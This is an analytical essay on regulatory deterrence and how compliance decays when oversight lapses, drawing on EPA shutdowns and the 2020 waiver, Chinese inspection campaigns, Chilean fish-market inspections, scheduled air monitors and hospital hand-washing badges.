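The US government shut down again for 43 days in October and November 2025. Wittenberg reports that the EPA had listed civil enforcement inspections among the activities that would stop, and that it sent its first furlough notices on 9 October. According to Truthout, most of its civil enforcement staff were at home by the end of October.

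Khanna said during the shutdown that she would expect similar behavior if plants faced similar incentives, but called this a suspicion, not an analysis. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of what coal plants did in those weeks.

The second shutdown would be harder to study. The EPA sent its staff home gradually, so federal oversight did not stop on a single day. Enforcement had also weakened beforehand. The agency was cutting its workforce by nearly a quarter, and the Justice Department had brought nine major civil pollution cases in the first eight months of President Trump's second term, compared with 53 in the same period of his first. If plants had already responded to these changes, the furlough may have made little further difference, and a small effect in 2025 would not show that compliance had become more robust.

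Continuous particle monitors, which already exist, would make such lapses less tempting. A 2012 rule let plants prove that they met the particle limit with either these monitors or a smokestack test every three months, though the cleanest plants needed a test only every three years. Some plants may therefore have measured particles continuously during the 2018–19 furlough. Comparing them with plants that relied on occasional tests would check the researchers' explanation better than comparing particles with gases, because the pollutant and the equipment would be the same.

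In 2024 the EPA required all coal plants to install the monitors, arguing that they reveal faulty equipment in real time and let neighbors see what a plant emits. It repealed the requirement in February 2026. EPA (2026) calls the 2012 rules highly effective and says the repeal restores certainty to industry without compromising public health. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA’s Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* notes that the agency chose not to put a monetary value on the harm to health when it weighed the repeal's costs and benefits. Plants can now keep using occasional tests, so during a future furlough many could again go weeks without anyone measuring their particle emissions.

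## The US environmental regulator's enforcement waiver of 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the EPA announced that it would generally not fine companies that missed routine pollution tests and reports because of the virus. The pollution limits still applied. In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Persico and Johnson (2021) estimate that over the following weeks pollution rose by 11.8% in counties with many industrial sites compared with counties that had few. This evidence is weaker than that from the 2018–19 government shutdown, when haze around coal plants also rose, because the pandemic changed traffic, production and staffing in the same weeks as the waiver.

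The 2020 lapse also affected the records that normally reveal violations. Companies ran far fewer smokestack tests. Recorded violations fell, but nobody can say how much of that fall reflected fewer actual violations.

### What the EPA promised

*COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020) set out the policy on 26 March and backdated it to 13 March. Bodine, who ran the EPA's enforcement office, wrote that the agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling, laboratory work, training or reporting if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause. Worker shortages, travel restrictions and slow laboratories could make some of this work impossible. According to Grist, the oil industry had also asked President Trump for relief in a letter six days before the policy was issued.

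A company did not have to tell the EPA that it was relying on the policy, but it had to make every effort to comply, keep a record of what it had missed and why, and hand over that record if the EPA asked. Bodine also promised to apply the policy to violations from this period even after the policy ended. A company that could plausibly blame the virus therefore had little to fear from a later review of its files.

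The promise did not cover pollution above the legal limits. For that, Bodine offered only to take the pandemic into account case by case, and companies whose pollution controls failed had to notify regulators quickly to qualify. EPA explained in its *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy* that saving money was no excuse. But regulators often rely on routine tests to find out whether a plant exceeds its limits, so the chance of detecting excess pollution fell even though the fine for it stayed the same.

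| Duty | What the EPA said it would do | What outsiders could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run routine tests and file scheduled reports | Seek no penalty if it agreed that Covid-19 was the cause | Missing tests and reports |
| Stay within pollution limits | Decide case by case | Air quality in the surrounding county |
| Report accidental spills and releases | Enforce as usual | Number of reported spills |

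State and local agencies also reduced their monitoring in 2020. They carry out about 98.5% of monitoring under the Clean Air Act, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021). Their monitoring of large polluters fell 16% below its usual level from April to June 2020, and their on-site checks fell 25% over the fiscal year. Georgia, for example, stopped on-site inspections from mid-March until the end of May.

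Many states also relaxed their own rules, as Evans, Grant and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States*. Grist cites an Associated Press count of more than 3,000 state waivers. The effect of the EPA's announcement is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the states' decisions and the absence of inspectors.

### The dispute over the policy

Andrew Wheeler, who headed the EPA, said the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all" (Reilly, 2020, *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*). Bodine made a similar argument, saying that she had no authority to suspend anyone's legal obligations and pointing out that the EPA had begun 275 civil enforcement actions since mid-March (Wilner, 2020, *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*).

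Critics objected that companies could stop monitoring without telling anyone. NRDC's *EPA's Policy of Ignoring Pollution Comes to an End* describes a petition by environmental groups to make companies publicly disclose when they did so. The groups sued when the EPA did not respond, but a judge ruled in July that they lacked standing. Nine states also sued. Joel Mintz, a former EPA enforcement lawyer, told Grist that companies and states had understood the policy as a suspension of enforcement, whether or not the agency intended that.

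Wheeler was right that the policy didn't allow anyone to exceed a limit, but that doesn't show how companies behaved once they had less reason to expect a test or a fine.

### Pollution in counties with many industrial sites

Persico and Johnson used the Toxics Release Inventory, an EPA register of facilities that release toxic chemicals, to study the waiver's effect on pollution. *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), an early version of their study, compares 650 counties with six or more registered sites to 1,456 with one to five. The pollution readings came from the EPA's air monitors, not from the companies, so a plant could not improve its result by failing to file a report.

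The researchers then applied difference-in-differences to readings from 24 February to 25 April 2020. After the announcement, fine particles rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic meter more in counties with many sites than in those with few. The early version gives this increase as 9% in one place and 12% in others. The July version gives 13%, and Grist reported 14% from a later unpublished version. These differences are small, and the increase in micrograms was almost the same in the May and July versions.

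The counties with many sites were much larger, with about 359,000 residents on average against 47,000 in the others. Cities probably lost more traffic during the lockdowns, which should have made their air cleaner and hidden part of any increase in industrial pollution. The researchers adjusted for stay-at-home orders and for how far people traveled, but in the early version they did not adjust the pollution estimate for the weather. A few weeks of still air over industrial regions could therefore have produced part of the rise.

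Grist reports that the same comparison for March in 2017, 2018 and 2019 showed no major differences. This makes a seasonal pattern an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out something unusual about the spring of 2020.

A journal rejected the first version of the study after reviewers suggested that sick workers, not lax companies, might have caused the extra pollution. In response, Persico excluded every county that had reported Covid-19 cases before the announcement and found similar results. This makes illness among a plant's own workers a less likely explanation. However, a plant in a county with no cases could still have polluted more because a contractor couldn't travel or a replacement part hadn't arrived, rather than because it no longer feared fines.

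Persico also found that the counties where pollution rose had more facilities that the EPA had previously classed as high-priority violators. If those facilities caused the rise, the waiver mattered most where compliance was already weak. But the monitors measure air quality across a whole area and can't show which plant polluted it. Counties with more industry are also likely to have more violators.

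The timing and the comparison with earlier years support the researchers' explanation but don't prove it, so an EPA spokeswoman went too far when she told Grist that there was "no support" in the research for blaming the policy. A smaller study of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, suggests that the oil industry may have polluted as much after the state's lockdown as before it, but found too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing.

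Persico and Johnson also estimate that Covid-19 deaths rose by 10.6% in the counties with many sites, but this effect is hard to isolate because the virus was spreading at different speeds in different places.

### Few companies claimed the exemption

Companies with permits to release waste into water must regularly report how much they discharge, often every month. Nost, Breseman and colleagues examined these reports in *More Permission to Pollute*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers that tracks federal environmental data. For March and April 2020, 16,550 facilities filed late or not at all, while only 325 told the EPA that Covid-19 had prevented them from filing.

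Bodine cited a similar number of claims, 352, as a sign that few companies had used the policy, and said they came from 0.6% of facilities with permits. That implies about 59,000 permitted facilities, so more than a quarter of them filed late or not at all.

The waiver can't explain most of the more than 350,000 missing or late reports, because companies had been neglecting these reports for years. The total was higher than in two of the three previous springs but lower than in the other. At least eight states had also warned that their computer systems might wrongly mark facilities as non-compliant.

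Still, the number of formal claims is a poor measure of the policy's influence, because a company that claimed the exemption identified itself to officials, who could then ask for proof. If it said nothing, it might have expected officials to overlook one more missing report among hundreds of thousands.

The fall in smokestack tests was much clearer. Companies carried out about 2,000 fewer in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019, a drop of 40%. Testing had been declining since 2016, but no drop in the preceding three years was this large. These tests are often the main check on particles, the pollutant that increased in Persico and Johnson's study.

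Travel restrictions probably explain some of the missing tests and reports. New York, New Jersey and Washington, which shut down early, had a disproportionate number of facilities that failed to file certain scheduled reports. But many facilities in the oil and gas regions of Texas and Oklahoma also failed to file, and Nost and colleagues note that these areas had not shut down.

### How missing reports can make records look clean

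Recorded violations of water pollution limits fell from about 25,000 in March and April 2019 to about 20,000 in the same months of 2020. Serious air violations fell too. Taken at face value, these numbers mean companies complied better during the waiver.

But officials learn of many violations from the companies' own tests and reports. If $V$ is the true number of violations and $q$ is the share that reaches the official record, the recorded number is

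$$R = qV.$$

If $q$ did not change, true violations of the water limits fell by 20%. But suppose 90% of violations were recorded in 2019 and only 65% in 2020. The true number would have risen 11%, from about 27,800 to 30,800. These shares are invented, and the real ones can't be determined from the records alone.

Nost and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether pollution fell. That may be slightly too pessimistic for water. The number of missing reports was high but not exceptional, so $q$ may not have dropped far, and factories that had closed or cut production probably committed fewer violations. The 40% fall in testing makes the official record for air pollution much harder to trust.

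The EPA's database added to the problem. The agency created a tag for water reports that a company could not file because of Covid-19, and the system did not automatically count a tagged report as a violation. Officials could check the company's explanation later and correct the entry, but if they never did, the missing report was not recorded as a violation.

Bodine told Wilner that the EPA would notice a missing report because it had a database. This is largely true for scheduled reports, since the database lists when each one is due, but officials still can't see how much the plant discharged. Accident reports are harder to track because they aren't scheduled. If a company hides a spill that nobody else notices, the database shows no gap. Reports of AI incidents have the same weakness, and some incidents stayed hidden for months.

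### Fewer reported spills

The EPA had expressly kept the duty to report accidental releases, but reports to the National Response Center, the federal contact point for oil and chemical spills, fell during the waiver. *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, Sathananthan's analysis for the environmental monitoring group SkyTruth, used the average of 2019 and 2021 to estimate that the center would normally have received about 10,900 reports between 13 March and 31 August 2020. It received 1,508 fewer, a drop of 14%.

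Sathananthan treats the shortfall as unreported spills, which assumes that as many spills happened in 2020 as in the years around it. There may have been fewer because there was less industrial activity. The analysis left out railway and other vehicle accidents, which removes one effect of the lockdowns but not the effect of idle factories.

About 45% of reports name no responsible company, and that share stayed about the same during the waiver, which also counts against widespread concealment. Sathananthan thinks most of these reports come from passers-by, so the share should have risen if companies had hidden spills while the public kept reporting them. The test is imperfect because people who stay at home notice fewer spills. Some companies may also have misread the policy as covering spills, in which case a narrow waiver would have weakened compliance with a duty it did not cover.

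### After 31 August 2020

On 29 June Bodine announced that the policy would end on 31 August, giving companies two months' notice. Little is known about what they did afterwards. Nost and colleagues cover only March and April, and the 2020 versions of Persico and Johnson's study cover only the spring. The closest evidence is that there were 15% more spill reports in the same months of 2021 than during the waiver. Companies may have become more careful about reporting, or the economic recovery may have brought more spills.

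A recovery would be difficult to measure from that date, because oversight did not return all at once. State and local monitoring of large polluters was already 9% above its usual level between July and September. The EPA kept its discretion to excuse individual violations after August. On the day the policy ended, the White House also told federal agencies to consider easing enforcement against companies that showed good faith, Grist reports.

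Some of the missing data cannot be recovered. Bodine had told companies that, once the policy ended, the EPA generally would not ask them to make up missed tests or reports that were due more often than every three months. Companies could still submit annual and twice-yearly reports late, but a plant that skipped its monthly water samples in April 2020 could not collect them in September.

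## Inspection campaigns at Chinese power plants and Chilean fish markets

In 2016 and 2017, central government inspectors spent about a month in each Chinese province. Sulfur dioxide around coal plants fell by about a quarter while they were there and returned to its earlier level within months after they left. In Chile, inspections of fish markets reduced illegal sales when vendors could not predict them, but inspections on a fixed schedule had no clear effect. The air around many US monitors that run only every sixth day is slightly cleaner on the days they run.

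The 2018–19 furlough and the 2020 waiver weakened normal enforcement, whereas the Chinese and Chilean governments temporarily added inspectors. Compliance after the extra inspectors left still shows how long deterrence lasts.

### China's one-month inspections

Between December 2015 and late 2017, inspection teams covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China in five rounds. They stayed four to five weeks, made unannounced visits to firms and took complaints from residents. Regional governments learned the details at most six weeks ahead, and at first it was unclear whether the teams would come back. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) reports that over the two years the campaign led to punishments for more than 29,000 companies, 1.4 billion yuan ($224 million) in fines and the detention of 1,527 people. The fines averaged less than $8,000 per punished company,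 so managers may have worried more about detention or a forced shutdown.

Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal plants in 89 cities, using the public air monitor nearest to each plant, which records sulfur dioxide every hour whether or not inspectors are in town. They compared the readings with those from 7 to 12 weeks before the inspectors arrived, then subtracted the change around similar plants in cities without inspectors. The government did not schedule provinces by how polluted they were, so dirtier cities were no more likely to be inspected early.

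Sulfur dioxide fell by about 22% to 24% during the inspections, according to *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023), which reports the drop as 25% to 27% on a logarithmic scale. The size of the drop is less certain than this range suggests, since *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu's 2023 doctoral thesis, puts it at 35% to 39%. The journal version, by Karplus and Wu, uses a form of difference-in-differences suited to inspections that start at different times.

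The plants had no time to build new equipment, but about 80% already had scrubbers. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin, which is a strong reason to leave it off. To check whether plants had just produced less electricity, the researchers looked at nitrogen oxides around plants with no equipment to remove them, where levels rise and fall with output. Those levels fell by only 3% to 7%, so most of the improvement must have come from switching on the scrubbers. For nearly six months afterwards, they were 3% to 6% above their earlier level, probably because plants were catching up on postponed production.

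### How long the improvement lasted

The difference in citywide average pollution between inspected and uninspected cities disappeared about eight weeks after the inspectors left. Pollution around the power plants seems to have taken longer to return to its old level. Karplus and Wu write in their introduction that it took two to three months, but in their detailed estimates it took 24 to 36 weeks.

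State-owned plants that answered to the national or a provincial government reverted fastest, though they had cleaned up as much as other plants during the inspections. City officials are supposed to enforce the rules at these plants but rank below the plants' owners, and officials in Hunan province were reportedly afraid to act against nationally owned companies. Managers at such plants could be fairly sure that nobody would punish them after the central inspectors left. Managers at plants that answered to the city had to wonder whether it had become stricter. Karplus and Wu suggest that this uncertainty took several months to clear up, after which those plants reverted too.

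In an earlier version of the paper, Karplus and Wu (2019) conclude that the plants lacked a reason to stay clean rather than the knowledge to do so. They point out that if the inspectors had taught managers how to reduce pollution, the improvement should have lasted, but it did not. Complaints from residents did not prolong the improvement.

Reversion was also strongest among the plants that could revert most easily. Among plants that answered to higher levels of government, pollution rose again at those with scrubbers but stayed low at those without. Plants without scrubbers had to cut pollution some other way, which may have been harder to undo.

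The central government could still read the automatic air monitors after the inspectors left, but this continuous measurement didn't keep Chinese plants clean. During the US furlough, by contrast, emissions of the two gases that sensors track showed no detectable rise. US plants need tradable permits for those gases, which may explain part of the difference. Karplus and Wu also point out that officials find it hard to tell when a plant has stopped running its scrubber, so managers may have thought they were unlikely to be caught.

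### Repeat inspections and conflicting studies

The government sent teams back in 2018 for a "look-back" round. Wu found that the effect shrank as plants learned how serious the campaign was. The central government's direct attention to plants that outranked their cities may have made the improvement last longer. When a second full round began in 2019, the inspectors also examined two nationally owned companies directly.

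Other researchers disagree about the first round. *How does Central Environmental Protection Inspection Affect Air Pollution Governance?* (Zhang, Zhao and Feng, 2024) used daily data from 337 cities and found that the first round improved air quality for a long time. It found no lasting benefit from the look-back round, which was followed by some "retaliatory pollution". *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also found a lasting effect of the first round, mainly on coarse particles and sulfur dioxide, but *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant fall in sulfur dioxide.

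These studies cover whole cities, where inspectors may have permanently closed some small polluters while power plants returned to their earlier emissions. That can't fully explain why the results differ, because Karplus and Wu's citywide averages also returned to normal. Long-term effects are hard to estimate because inspectors had visited every province by the end of 2017, leaving no uninspected cities for comparison. There is fairly good evidence that power plants reverted, but not enough to conclude that the campaign left no lasting improvement anywhere.

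### Surprise visits to Chilean fish markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and critically endangered fish, every September, when it reproduces. Fishermen work at night from hundreds of villages, so the national fisheries service decided to enforce the ban at outdoor markets instead. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe an experiment they ran with the service in September 2015. They assigned inspections at random, so they didn't need a natural experiment.

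Fish vendors in Chile travel in groups between neighborhood markets, usually returning to each one twice a week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 such groups to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of them on a fixed timetable, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., and the other 44 on days that changed from week to week. The number of visits did not depend on the type of schedule. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

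The researchers measured sales by sending 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. Most of the shoppers were women aged 40 to 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits during the ban without knowing which markets the inspectors were targeting. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

| How the inspectors visited | Change in the share of stalls selling any hake, compared with uninspected groups | Distinguishable from zero? |
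|---|---|---|
| On unpredictable days | Down 19 percentage points | Yes |
| On a fixed schedule | Down 6 points | No |
| Once a week | Down 16 points | Borderline |
| Twice a week | Down 7 points | No |

The gap between unpredictable and fixed schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). But the 19-point estimate of how well surprise visits worked is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 38 points. The gap between weekly and twice-weekly visits could easily be due to chance.

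Over the same weeks, the share of stalls selling hake also fell by 36 percentage points in the groups that inspectors did not visit, far more than the further drop that inspections produced in any other group. Some of the uninspected vendors may have heard about inspections elsewhere, or their suppliers may have caught less hake. Many may also have obeyed the ban once September was under way, whatever the chance of a fine.

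### Hidden and "frozen" fish

Vendors who kept selling hake found two ways to avoid fines. Some hid it, often in a cooler behind their price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" hake was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

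Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak extend the deterrence model to cover such tricks. Let $v$ be a day's profit from hake, with $m$ and $f$ again the perceived chance of an inspection and the fine. A vendor who sells openly can expect to earn

$$v - mf.$$

If hiding the fish fools an inspector with probability $g$ and costs the vendor $c$ in lost customers and effort, the expected profit from selling it secretly is

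$$v - m(1-g)f - c.$$

Suppose a vendor makes $20 a day selling hake, the fine is $200 and the vendor expects an inspection on 15% of days. Selling openly would lose $10 a day on average, so the vendor stops. But if hiding the fish works 60% of the time and costs $3 a day, selling secretly earns an average of $5 a day. Each visit makes vendors expect more visits, which discourages sales, but it also shows them where inspectors look, which raises $g$.

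The mystery shoppers found that vendors rarely hid or froze hake at the start of the month, but by the end nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold it did one or the other. After four visits, almost all of them did, though few stalls were still selling hake by then. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometers from any inspected one, the shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake after the inspections began.

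These tricks would have made the inspections look more successful than they were. The share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points where inspections were the only intervention. When the shoppers also counted hidden and frozen fish, the drop was 13 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Officials who relied on what firms let them see would have overestimated compliance, as with the missing pollution reports during the EPA's waiver.

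The researchers also tested letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers to respect the ban. Where this was the only measure, the share of stalls selling any hake fell by 13 percentage points, about as much as with inspections, though this result is also only borderline significant. None of the vendors there hid or froze fish. Hiding hake from an inspector is useful to a vendor only if customers still want to buy it. The Chilean government later expanded the information campaign.

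### Cleaner air on monitored days

Many US particle pollution monitors use filters that staff must change and analyze by hand. To save money, the EPA lets hundreds of sites sample only once every six days, and it has published the sampling calendar in advance each year. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days around 1,193 such sites.

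The air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Anything other than the monitoring schedule is hard to credit as the cause, since neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. At monitoring sites that the EPA shut down, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had previously been monitored. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on those days, not shifting them to other days.

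The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month. If ground readings followed the satellite data and the gap stayed at 7% all year, a county with a true average of 15.9 micrograms per cubic meter would record 15.0, which was then the limit. The EPA uses these readings to decide whether a whole county meets the limit. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money, so local officials have a reason to care about pollution on monitored days.

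Zou found some evidence that people act on the monitoring schedule. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be large in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run well below capacity and can more easily shift production by a day. A factory can pollute more on an unmonitored day and still stay within its permit, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to a known schedule than of violations.

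It is unclear whether monitoring every third day would solve the problem. Zou found almost no gap at sites on that schedule, but the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that air there was 9% worse when the monitors were off. Paul Bergstrand, discussing the report in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), said the gap was 4% even at daily monitors. Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so polluters timing their emissions to the schedule can't explain the 4% gap and may not explain all of the 9%.

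The Inspector General's office found no proof of deliberate cheating at any specific site. However, it cited an earlier case in which an unnamed Texas entity used state data to time its pollution so that a nearby monitor would record lower readings (Reilly, 2025, *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*).

### Why a fixed schedule works like a series of short lapses

Suppose an inspector visits a firm on one day in six and can detect only that day's violations. Breaking the rule saves the firm $s$ a day, and the fine is $f$. If the firm can't predict the visit, it expects to pay $f/6$ for each day of violations, so it complies every day as long as

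$$\frac{f}{6} > s.$$

If the firm knows the schedule, a violation is certain to be fined on inspection day and never fined on the other five days. The firm therefore complies only on inspection day, however large the fine. The number of inspections is the same, but oversight now lapses for five days between visits.

Air pollution near the US monitors fell on monitored days, though most of it remained, and returned to its usual level the next day. Similarly, the same Chilean vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays without inspections. However, inspectors had partly chosen which markets to visit, so this comparison was not random.

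Residual deterrence therefore seems to depend heavily on what firms know about the next visit. It lasted less than a day near the US monitors, where the monitoring schedule was public, and weeks or months in China, where plants did not know whether the inspectors would return. The Chinese plants with the least reason to fear local officials were the first to return to their old behavior. The Chilean experiment can't show how long vendors would have stayed careful after the last inspection, because selling hake became legal again on 1 October.

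Unpredictable visits are not always better. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency with very few inspectors does better in the long run by concentrating on one market, because visits spread across all of them would be too rare to deter anyone. Unpredictable visits also cost more, because inspectors have to be on call for longer. Zou doubts that even a random calendar for the US monitors, drawn up each January, would stay secret, because the local agencies that would need to see it are among those with a reason to game it. Continuous monitors would avoid this problem, but at the replacement rate Zou observed, the US fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

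## Hospital hand-washing after electronic monitoring ended

Between 2010 and 2013, thousands of US hospital staff wore badges that recorded whether they washed their hands, and they washed much more often while wearing them. In the few units that later gave up the badges, hand-washing fell to its old level or somewhat lower. Staff on a Danish surgical ward also washed less after managers stopped discussing the results with them. But families in rural India kept washing more often after researchers stopped monitoring them, so a monitored routine can become a habit.

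The Chinese power plants that went back to polluting had been under inspection for only about a month, which may be too short to form a habit. Hospital staff were monitored for much longer and had far more practice. A nurse may have up to 100 occasions to wash in a 12-hour shift, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Washing takes seconds and every nurse knows the reason for it, so monitoring should easily make it a habit. Some AI duties also depend on individuals repeating a routine, such as a recruiter's duty to check the applicants that software rejected.

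### How the hospitals measured hand-washing

Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 units at 42 hospitals for three and a half years in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017). Their data cover more than 5,200 caregivers and 20 million occasions when someone should have washed their hands. Each caregiver wore a radio badge, and sensors recorded when the caregiver entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitizer dispenser there. Managers could see each caregiver's results and discuss them with that caregiver, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016).

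The dispensers counted every use, even when staff wore no badges. Proventix, the company that sold the system, collected these counts for a few weeks before the badges went live, and some hospitals kept collecting them after staff stopped wearing badges. The researchers could therefore measure hand-washing as dispenser uses per bed per day both before the badges were introduced and after they were dropped. Staff could see that individual monitoring had ended, but they were still supposed to wash their hands.

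This count is cruder than the badge data because it doesn't show how often someone entered a room without washing. When more beds are empty, the count falls even if staff are just as careful.

The units started using badges at different times over three years, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends, such as a public hygiene campaign. Staff without badges didn't change their behavior, which suggests that people responded to being individually identifiable and not just to the new equipment.

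### The rise and the slow decline

| | Before the badges | With the badges | After the badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, share of occasions on which staff washed | About 40% | About 55% on average | – |
| All units, dispenser uses per bed per day | 28.4 | 46 at launch | – |
| Units that gave up the badges, share of occasions | About 46% | – | About 44% |
| Units that gave up the badges, uses per bed per day | 35 | – | 28.4 |

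The percentages come from RFID Journal and the dispenser counts from UCLA Anderson Review. Hand-washing improved until the 20th month, then declined slowly, and by the third year it was back to where it had been in the first month with badges. The researchers calculated that at this rate it would take ten years to fall to its pre-badge level. That is a long extrapolation from three and a half years of data, and only staff in the earliest units had worn badges for three years.

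The researchers did not study what managers did with the results, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Staff may have learned that a low score had no consequences, in which case the hospitals had monitoring without much enforcement. They may also have just stopped noticing the badges.

Hand-washing improved in 55 of the 71 units, and units where staff already washed more often gained more from the badges. This is surprising, because those units had less room to improve. In an earlier conference abstract, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) attribute the larger gains to stronger social norms in those units. But if the researchers compared raw dispenser counts, workload could explain part of the pattern. A unit where nurses enter rooms twice as often would have both a higher starting count and a larger rise, even if its nurses were no more conscientious.

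### Did hand-washing really fall below its starting level?

Few units gave up the badges. The conference abstract reports nine units, while RFID Journal reports 12 units at nine hospitals. The lower number may include only units that kept counting dispenser uses. Hospitals that stopped counting may have cared less about hand-washing, so their results could have been worse.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. A drop from 46% to 44% is a relative decline of about 4%, but a drop from 35 uses to 28.4 is a decline of 19%. UCLA Anderson Review gives 28.4 as both the starting count for all units and the final count for those that gave up the badges, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

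The difference matters because a single unit could have caused the smaller drop. If eight of nine equally large units returned to 46% and the ninth fell to 28%, the average would be 44%. One site did fall 75.6% from its peak, which would take a unit from 60% to below 15%. One unit alone could not have caused the 19% drop, because the other eight would still average 35% and the ninth can't fall below zero.

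Chance may also have contributed to the decline. The units that gave up the badges had started above the average for all units, but their baseline covered only a few weeks. If some of them happened to wash unusually often in those weeks, their rates would probably have fallen a little anyway. The evidence that the improvement disappeared is therefore much stronger than the evidence that staff ended up washing less often than at baseline.

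Either result is evidence against the idea that monitoring had made hand-washing a habit. Hospitals typically stopped using the monitoring badges after about a year, when the money ran out. In the average unit, hand-washing was still improving at that point, so the fall after monitoring ended was not just an early start to the slow decline.

### Why staff might wash less than before

Staats and colleagues suggest that monitoring may have displaced the staff's own motives. A nurse who used to wash to protect patients starts washing because of the badge, and has neither reason once the badge is gone. Economists and psychologists call this crowding out. In the terms of the deterrence model, a caregiver washes if

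$$a + mf > c.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the person's own motive, $mf$ is the expected penalty for not washing, and $c$ is the effort. The penalty can be as mild as an awkward talk with a manager. Suppose $a$ is 5 and $c$ is 4, so a nurse washes without monitoring. A monitoring badge adds an expected penalty of 3 but lowers $a$ to 3. The nurse still washes, because the total of 6 is more than 4. Once the badge is removed, $a$ is still 3, which is less than 4, so the nurse stops washing.

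Some research on other workplaces is consistent with this. Fortune (2022) describes studies in which monitored employees felt less responsible for their own conduct and were more likely to act against their own moral standards. In one study of 100 employees, the monitored ones were also more likely to steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Misconduct could instead lead to monitoring if employers monitor the people they trust least.

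The hospital data only partly fit this explanation. If badges strongly displaced people's own motives, the most conscientious units should have gained the least from them, but they gained the most. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai said the team had predicted from earlier research on crowding out that compliance might fall, but added, "We do not have the data to get into the underlying psychology."

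Staff may also have taken the removal of the badges as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand-washing. This would lower compliance even if staff's own motives for washing were unchanged, because people take cues from their managers about which rules matter. The dispenser counts can't distinguish this explanation from crowding out, since both predict the same fall at the same time. A hospital could test it by removing badges from randomly chosen units and having managers in half of them keep stressing hand-washing. If compliance fell less in those units, the signal from managers would explain at least part of the fall.

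Finally, the units that gave up the badges may have differed from the rest. The researchers compared each unit with its own past, which rules out a lasting difference, such as a more careless staff, as the cause of the fall, but not a change at about the same time. For example, a hospital that runs out of money for badges may also be cutting staff, and tired people wash their hands less. In an earlier study of 35 hospitals, the same researchers found that caregivers washed their hands on 43% of occasions at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end. Budget cuts could therefore have caused some of the fall without any change in motives.

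### A Danish ward where the sensors stayed

*Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stangerup, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) followed 19 doctors and 53 nurses on a 29-bed surgical ward. From January to April 2019, the head nurse or the hygiene coordinator presented the ward's results at biweekly meetings. Then the meetings stopped, but staff kept wearing sensors on their name tags.

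| Period | What managers did | Share of occasions on which staff washed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2019 | Discussed results at biweekly meetings | 58% |
| November 2019 to March 2020 | No meetings | 46% |
| October to December 2020 | No meetings, but stressed pandemic hygiene rules | 34% |

The sensors were anonymous, so managers could not have singled anyone out even while the meetings were going on. The first drop is therefore unlikely to have come from less fear of personal punishment. Staff more likely responded to losing the reminders and their managers' attention. This supports the idea that US staff took the end of the badges as a signal, and it resembles the finding that US firms treat news of another company's fine mainly as a reminder.

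Hand-washing before touching a patient, which protects the patient, dropped quickly after the meetings ended and stayed low. Hand-washing after touching a patient, which also protects the caregiver, declined more gradually, so self-interest seems to have slowed the decline without preventing it.

The further drop to 34% is harder to interpret, because one would expect a pandemic to make people wash more. The rate did rise in March and December 2020, when the threat was most obvious. During the pandemic the ward put out loose bottles of sanitizer without sensors, so the true rate was probably higher than 34%. The hospital also tested patients for Covid-19 before admission, which may have reassured staff.

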